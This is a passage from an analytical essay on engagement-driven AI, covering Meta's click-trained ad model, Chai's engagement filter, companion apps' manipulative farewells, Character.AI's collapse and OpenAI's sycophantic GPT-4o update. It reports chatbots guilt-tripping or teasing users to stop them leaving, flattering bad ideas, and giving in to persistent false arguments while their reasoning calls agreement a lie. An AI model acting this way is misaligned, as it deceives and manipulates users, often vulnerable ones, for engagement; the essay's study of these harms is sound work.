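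Advertisers can't easily avoid this by comparing people who happened to see an ad with people who didn't. Suppose that showing an ad costs half a cent and each sale brings $30 of profit. The ad breaks even if one in 6,000 people who see it buys because of it. If the advertiser aimed the ad at people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even. A model trained on such records could learn to credit ads with purchases that would have happened anyway.

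Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. They also expected the difficulty to favour very large companies, which have enough customers to run useful experiments. Meta's apps had 3.43 billion users in 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports* (2025). A bookshop will never collect 32 million views of one ad, but Meta can pool results from millions of advertisers. Scarce purchase data is therefore a much bigger obstacle for advertisers than for Meta when it trains the model.

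### Clicks and changed minds

AdLlama's training rewarded clicks but not lasting changes in belief, so the model could improve without learning to change people's minds. A click made out of curiosity counted in full, even if the person left the advertiser's site five seconds later with the same opinion of the product. AdLlama also wrote only short texts, held no conversations and was trained on a single round of old data. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the kind of persuasion Barnes feared most, in which people come to trust an AI above other sources.

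But manipulation can harm people without changing their lasting beliefs. For example, a lender might advertise to people in debt. If alarming wording attracts more clicks than a plain statement of the interest rate, RLPF will favour the alarming wording. The people who click may be the most desperate. The ad only has to influence who visits the lender's website and their state of mind when they arrive, because the lender can use the site to finish persuading them.

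Training on purchases would remove some of these problems and could make others worse. As in the ad auction, it would discourage ads that attract only idle curiosity, but it would not discourage false claims that sell. It would also reward the model more directly for influencing the decision to buy.

RLPF also works with any measure that a company can collect. Jiang and colleagues suggest applying it to marketing emails, product descriptions and vaccination campaigns. They also suggest training customer-service agents on satisfaction scores, which would bring it closer to the experiments in which models learned to deceive from audience feedback. Training on clicks makes AdLlama less dangerous than a system trained to change beliefs, but Meta used clicks mainly because they were the easiest thing to measure, so that protection could disappear once a company has better data.

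### Ads by AI and by people

Meta's test compared two AI models, so it could not show whether AI writes better ads than people do. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested that question in *LLM-Generated Ads*, using 1,200 Americans and ads for an invented phone called the Xphone.

In the first study, 400 people chose between one-line ads written by humans and by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They chose the AI ads 51.1% of the time and the human ads 48.9%, which is not a significant difference. Each ad targeted a personality trait. People who were open to new experiences rated the advertised phone 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI ad written for them, while other people gave it 3.71. The AI ad for anxious people worked no better on them than on anyone else.

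The second study used newer LLMs for the text and an image generator for the pictures. Each of the 800 participants saw one human ad and one AI ad based on the same kind of appeal, and 59.1% preferred the AI ad. The size of the advantage depended on the appeal:

| Appeal | Preferred the AI ad | Preferred the human ad |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Consensus (popularity) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
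| Cognition (product features) | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Scarcity (limited time or stock) | 51.5% | 48.5% |

The AI ads had their largest advantage when they appealed to authority and consensus, which relied on claims that viewers couldn't check. The Xphone doesn't exist, so no expert had endorsed it and nobody owned one. The human ads made the same kinds of unfounded claim, so the AI was not less honest. The AI ads had no significant advantage when they appealed to scarcity, which Meguellati and colleagues attribute to shoppers' suspicion of obvious pressure.

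The results are weaker evidence about AI advertising in general than the number of participants might suggest, because everyone in a group judged the same two ads. The second study therefore compared only four pairs of ads. Many people mentioned colours and images in their reasons, and the study can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the words. Participants said which ad they preferred but didn't spend any money.

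Participants who correctly identified the AI ad were almost evenly split: 50.3% had chosen it and 49.7% had chosen the human ad. Meguellati and colleagues argue that AI ads win even when people recognise them, but they compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who chose human ads. Participants guessed which ad was AI-made after choosing, so some may have assumed that the ad they already disliked was the AI one.

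### Meta's automation of advertising since AdLlama

Meta has since extended its AI tools far beyond text. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2025 that Meta wanted AI to create and target whole ads from a product picture and a budget by the end of 2026. Much of this is now in place. In Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools, the advertiser provides a goal, a budget, a country and some material (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). Meta's systems then determine who sees which version, where and at what price.

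Meta (2026) told investors that 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for creating ads by July 2026. PPC Land reports that the number was 8 million in the first quarter, up from 4 million a few months earlier. The tools, which also make video, reached a revenue rate of $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Meta's company update *2026* (2026). By October 2026, marketers could use Meta's Ads Creative Studio to produce versions of one video with different lengths, captions and endings, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).

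AdLlama learned from old ads that people had written, and Jiang and colleagues proposed training later versions on the results of ads the model itself had written. In June 2026, Meta gave selected advertisers a tool that studies which of their ads perform well, then generates and tests new ones based on them. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next", according to Social Media Today's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*. This cycle of writing and testing ads need not involve retraining the underlying model.

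More automation makes it harder for advertisers to catch false claims in their ads. Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) reports that Meta's newer system for matching ads to users encourages advertisers to upload many different ads. One client asked an agency for 300 pieces, and the job grew to 1,000 once the agency had planned for different audiences. People review each ad less carefully when there are a thousand than when there are five. Marketers also complained that Meta switched on new AI features without telling them, and one compared finding them to playing Whac-A-Mole. Meta responded that since March 2026 it has saved advertisers' choice to opt out of its AI changes to ads. The marketers still thought full automation was some way off, and many of their clients avoided AI-generated images because of the legal risks.

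Meta's wider advertising system relies less on clicks alone. Meta now offers a feature that aims for incremental conversions, meaning those that would not have happened without the ad. According to Meta's update, a new version in late 2025 produced 24% more of them than its standard method. Incremental conversions are close to the effect that Lewis and Rao found hard to measure, though Meta's figure comes without the details needed to check it. In October 2026, Meta credited its ad models and AI-based understanding of users with contributing to an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Those gains come largely from choosing which ad each person sees, but the same purchase data could also train a successor to AdLlama.

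## Companion chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Meta rewarded AdLlama for winning a single click, but companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, can hold a person's attention for hours. Their makers can measure how long people stay and whether they come back the next day. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, described how it had tuned a chatbot on such signals. In 2025, a team led from Harvard Business School recorded how Chai and five other apps responded when a user said goodbye.

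### How companion apps make money

Most companion apps sell subscriptions, advertising or extra features. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price, so the app's income from each one depends on how long they stay. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and 20% of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.20, or five months, and pays $50. If the app cuts cancellations to 15%, the average rises to 6.7 months and about $67, a third more. Advertising income depends more directly on time spent in the app, because an app can show roughly twice as many ads in an hour as in half an hour.

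Long conversations also cost the company money, because a companion app has to run a language model for every reply, whereas a video site can show the same clip to a million people very cheaply. A subscriber who chats all day pays the same $10 as one who chats for ten minutes, but costs far more to serve. A subscription app therefore does best with people who are attached enough to renew but don't talk too much. An app funded by advertising makes money from longer use as long as the ads for each extra hour bring in more than the computing costs.

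Either kind of app loses money when people leave for good. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, note that companion apps often have sessions as long as video games do but lose many of their users in the long run. Companies that make general assistants face some of the same pressure, and OpenAI also tracks whether people return to ChatGPT.

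### Chai's filter for engaging replies

Chai's users talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company tried to make these characters more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an open model that was small even then, with further training on novels. (Training it on ordinary conversation had made it bland.)

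The researchers took most of their labels from users' ordinary behavior instead of paying raters. One label recorded whether the conversation continued. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, for example, they might mark the first eight as engaging and the last two as unengaging, assuming that the last two had made the user lose interest. Another label recorded whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply, which counted against the original. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies, but these were less useful because 84% were the maximum four stars.

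The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the labels. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest score:

reply shown = the r among r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ with the largest R(r)

where R(r) is the predicted probability that the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged and only selects from what it would have written anyway. RL, which Irvine and colleagues saw as a later step, could push a chatbot towards replies that it would otherwise almost never write.

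To test the filters, Chai ran A/B tests on its users. Short tests compared the length of conversations over about twelve hours. The most promising filters went on to a thirty-day test with new users, at least 10,000 in each group. The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70% longer and an increase in retention of more than 30%, as though one had led to the other. But in the test that produced the retention figure, conversations grew much less:

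| What the filter predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All these changes are relative to the same chatbot without a filter, and the retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The paper is a rough company draft in which some numbers are still marked "X", but the tests were large enough that it is hard to doubt the filters worked.

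The filter that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention a month later, so Chai would have chosen poorly if it had looked only at conversation length. This is some evidence against the idea that the fastest signal is always the best one commercially. But a user's request for another reply also arrives within seconds, and it predicted well who would return. A company can therefore use fast feedback to serve a long-term business goal if it picks the right kind.

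Computing costs and slower responses kept Chai choosing from four replies. Choosing from sixteen lengthened conversations by another 13.6% but required generating four times as many replies, and one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times as large added 5 points. A popular app therefore has an advantage in this kind of tuning, because its users supply the examples for free.

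None of the labels recorded why someone kept talking. A reply that cheers up a lonely person and a reply that makes him feel guilty about leaving both count as engaging if he answers. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people stay when they enjoy the conversation, but didn't measure loneliness, sleep or anything else about users' lives outside the app.

The first label also penalizes goodbyes. Suppose a user says it is time for bed. If the chatbot wishes her good night, the conversation ends and the reply counts as unengaging. If it instead mentions a secret, and she spends several messages trying to find out what it is, the reply counts as engaging. A reward model trained on millions of conversations could learn to score the second reply higher, even if nobody at Chai wanted that. Irvine and colleagues did not check whether their model had learned this.

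### What six apps said to users who were leaving

De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chats, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. They then tested how six popular apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish) replied to farewells. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell, such as a remark that it was time to head out. They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

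PolyBuzz tried to keep the user talking in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a well-being app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the share across all 1,200 replies is 31%.

The manipulative replies fell into six kinds. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned. Some pressed the user to answer a question, and others hinted at something the user would miss. A few carried on as if the user had said nothing. In the sixth kind, the chatbot wouldn't let the user go, for instance by grabbing their arm in role-play.

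De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 Americans chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, received at random either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange with an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

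| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the six apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Chatbot will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Something to miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
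| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most effective reply was a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. The paper's claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to fourteen times comes from this reply and refers to the number of messages. The reply added 82 seconds to the conversation, which is a small effect on one evening, though an app could repeat it every evening. The participants were also paid and had no prior relationship with Jessie, so they may have reacted differently from people with a companion of their own.

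The hint made people more curious, and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, helped to explain why they stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a scale of 100 but left enjoyment almost unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Anger played a part with all five manipulative replies. It led people to send more messages but did not keep them noticeably longer, which fits a short burst of complaint. Some people asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving.

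An app that counted messages would have recorded the complaints as engagement. So would Chai's label for continued conversation, at least if the user complained more than once.

The experiments show that these replies can delay people from leaving, but not that any company trained its chatbot to use them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, so some replies, such as a jealous vampire seizing the user's arm, may only reflect the character's role. Models trained on fiction have also learned from many scenes in which one person begs another to stay. If an app promotes the characters with the most chats, clingy characters could become more common without any training to make them clingy.

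Comparing the apps doesn't settle the matter. Flourish fits a financial explanation, since it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, but it also differs from most of the others in having a single supportive companion instead of a large cast of characters. Chai fits less well, because it had published its method for tuning chatbots on engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps besides Flourish. Chai may have changed its models since 2023, or its filter may have favoured other kinds of reply.

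### Comfort and backlash

Many people like their companion chatbots, and some probably benefit from them. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that talking to one can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. An extra hour with a chatbot may be good for someone who would otherwise have spent it alone and miserable, so time spent is a poor measure of either harm or enjoyment.

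In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. Most participants resisted manipulation when they saw it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants also tended to overlook flattery and other tactics that looked like normal chatbot behavior. Their preferences matter, but a person can enjoy hearing that a chatbot exists only for her and still be misled about what it is.

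A company also has selfish reasons to avoid the cruder tactics. One of them, restraint, kept people in the chat for an extra 47 seconds but raised their stated intention to leave the app from 46 to 74. At the illustrative $50 per subscriber, losing one new subscriber in a hundred costs 50 cents per sign-up, far more than an app could earn from ads in an extra minute. A company would probably notice the loss in thirty-day tests like Chai's, but might miss it if it ran only twelve-hour tests.

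This reasoning offers little protection against messages hinting that users will miss something if they leave. Such a hint kept people talking longest, and those who read it were no more inclined to leave the app than those who read the neutral reply. The comparison may make the hint look a little better than it is, because the neutral reply was rather curt. People also read the hint only once. A user who sees one every night, and each time finds that it leads to nothing much, may well get tired of it. Nobody in these experiments used an app for long enough to show whether that happens.

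### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI has succeeded in holding users' attention but has not become rich from it. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2025 it had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The average was 70 minutes for Instagram and 95 for TikTok. Barnes had expected such long hours to make AI companions influential. But the company was earning only about $30 million a year, mostly from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, and had just started to sell ads, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

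Character.AI has faced lawsuits over harm to children. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had sexually abused him. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats (Harrison Dupré, *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*). Early in 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Those cases ended without a verdict on whether the chatbots' design had caused the deaths and injuries. Kentucky and Pennsylvania also sued, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for companion chatbots.

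Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. By then it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day in conversation, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*. That average had apparently risen by half in little more than a year, while the number of users fell by 40%. It may have risen only because lighter users left, without the remaining users talking more than before.

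Character.ai took in $5.3 million in August 2026, its best month, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads. Computing had cost $56.1 million since January, or about $7 million a month. Finance.ua reports that each active user brought in 44 cents a month and used 58 cents of computing. Staff cost another $2.5 million a month, and total losses came to $8 million or $9 million. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company partly blamed its legal costs but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without them. Computing and staff alone cost far more each month than the company earned in its best month.

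Character.AI's ads brought in only about 36 cents for every dollar the company spent on computing, so an extra hour of chat from someone who would never subscribe probably lost money. Long conversations made money only if they led people to subscribe or keep subscribing.

Character.AI cut its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, partly by switching to simpler models, according to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026). If the cost of a reply fell by another two thirds and ad prices held, ads alone would roughly cover the computing, and the company would have a reason to keep even its free users talking. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the incentive to hold people's attention will go away.

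Other companion apps have done better. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the sector's mobile revenue reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its level three years earlier. According to Sacra's investor research, *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, Chai brings in about $40 million a year and keeps costs down by using smaller models, while Replika earns more per user by relying on subscriptions. Revenue isn't profit, but these apps suggest that Character.AI's trouble came partly from how it paid for its conversations.

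The lawsuits did make harm expensive, but slowly. Garcia sued in 2024, and the settlements came in 2026. A thirty-day test could not have measured those costs, so a team choosing between two versions of a chatbot would have had to use judgment to anticipate them.

In December 2026, Character.AI announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, would buy the app for just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, as Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports. Disney would pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. A Delaware court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

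The buyer would also receive adult users' chat histories, and 42 state attorneys general have opposed the sale of user data. In their court filing, the states point out that people revealed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts in these chats, and argue that the contract would not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests. Character.AI replies that the buyer wants to run the platform, not trade in data, and that the sale will not include the accounts or data of under-18s. The histories would also be useful for running the platform, because they show what people confided and which replies kept them talking. Chai used much the same kind of record to train its filter.

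## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Unlike companion apps, which sell attachment, ChatGPT is used mostly for help with tasks such as homework, code or a difficult email. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Nobody seems to have ordered the flattery, so the case is a good test of Barnes's central scenario, in which an assistant learns from ratings to tell people what they want to hear.

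### How OpenAI combined its reward signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, explains how the company makes an update. OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it to imitate good answers, and then uses RL with several reward signals to rate each reply. These signals measure whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

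The weight on each signal decides what happens when they disagree. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how much they can matter. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest,

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

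The honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when w, the weight on approval, is 0.2, but the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68 when w is 0.4. The scores are equal when w is one third. If w starts at zero, two changes that each add 0.2 would therefore look harmless separately, but together they would make the flattering reply win.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an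 early assessment and didn't say what the primary signal was.

ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Later research makes a broad effect more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

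The company's shorter first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of questions, checks its safety, has experienced staff talk to it, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The model did well on the fixed questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No release test tracked sycophancy. Some of the experienced staff said the model felt slightly off, so OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

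The A/B test was a weak safeguard. It compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings. If users favored flattery in the training data, they would probably favor it in the test too. With more testers, OpenAI would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

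### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the winning version, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's own account mentions usage patterns in general but not daily returns.

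Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that tracking how often people used the chatbot had been controversial when it began in early 2023. Researchers had asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

The employees also describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the disagreement may be over how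 plainly anyone raised it about this version.

OpenAI restored a version called GG, which dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

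They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told one man, an accountant, that he was living in a computer simulation. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. HH was also online for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the crises through the spring and summer, when GPT-4o remained the default.

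A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also gives a reason to distrust usage as a measure of success. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and unwell people may turn to ChatGPT more often. In either case, a company that judged satisfaction by return visits would count them among its most satisfied customers.

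### Commercial pressure or a measurement error

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users saw chatbots' sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep them coming back, while others saw it as a by-product of training.

There is a good case that OpenAI simply made a mistake. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. ChatGPT also carried no advertising yet, so extra use brought in little money directly. If OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to flatter users, it would have had some reason to keep the version they returned to most, though public embarrassment could have outweighed that.

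OpenAI launched the update over the objections of staff whose job was to judge ChatGPT's tone, because users had scored it higher. A mistake in training doesn't explain that decision. OpenAI told the reporters that it tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but the data look the same whether ChatGPTted someone's code or told them they were a genius. A research group with nothing to sell could also have trained a flattering model on thumbs ratings, but it would have had less reason to release it over its own testers' objections.

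Commercial pressure on OpenAI probably mattered most at that last step, and earlier, when it made user approval and return visits so important. This doesn't show that anyone knowingly traded users' interests for growth.

Sycophancy also has sources other than user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. Training on preferences raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

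These results don't rule out the thumbs data as a cause of the sycophancy, because the open models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse answers, whereas OpenAI added its users' reactions to a system that had already been through several rounds of training. The results do suggest that a company could stop using feedback altogether and still have a sycophantic model.

### Complaints in both directions

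Almost as soon as HH launched, users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI reversed the update three days after completing the launch. This was a kind of market correction, and it came far faster than the lawsuits against Character.AI.

The rollback corrected only the most blatant flattery. It made GG the default again, and GG had been online for about a month without needing to be withdrawn. The A/B testers had liked even HH, perhaps because each of them saw only a few pleasant replies, while the public could compare hundreds of absurd ones on social media.

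In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. Users can now choose ChatGPT's personality.

That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman later called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism took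 this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for engagement. It might, but user signals also include a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, so using them better wouldn't necessarily make the chatbot more sycophantic.

Some users remained devoted to GPT-4o until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026. Shortly before then, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. One user wrote that any model can say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

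Experiments on what users want have had mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found a clear preference for validation, and warned that this preference could give companies an incentive to supply it.

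In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that users considered a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The 1,500 participants made decisions about money, policy and other matters after talking to a chatbot. Even the standard version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination.

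These findings are compatible if people like some validation but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to the level of validation users like best. That would fit the reactions to GG, HH and GPT-5 quite well. Competition would then discourage extreme sycophancy but leave companies a reason to keep a moderate amount.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. OpenAI later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for new models.

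OpenAI's first account also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but neither account explains how to measure it. Even satisfaction after a year would be a proxy, since users who are told all year that they are always right may be very satisfied.

In the most direct change, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score in the training reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI chose what counted as sycophancy in both training and testing, so the model may have improved more on OpenAI's measure than on others.

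OpenAI also kept training on signals from users. GPT-5 includes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include which replies users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Outside tests support the claim that ChatGPT improved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each and found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Researchers in New York and London had chatbots talk to a simulated user with delusions. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. The research group Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or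 encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. By then OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm that people attributed to GPT-4o.

Newer models still give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a mistaken user who made a new argument every turn and never conceded. The table gives the share of 100 false assumptions and 100 stereotypes that each model had endorsed after 5 and 25 turns.

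| Model | False assumptions, 5 turns | 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In 2% to 8% of the factual cases, the model didn't give the right answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though a human checker agreed with it on 88% of a sample. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, one of the questions. But the people in the worst GPT-4o cases talked to it for hours a day, so a test of one or two replies would miss how a model behaves in long conversations, which matters most for them.

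Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie just before the model agreed. This looks more like pleasing the user than being persuaded by a bad argument.

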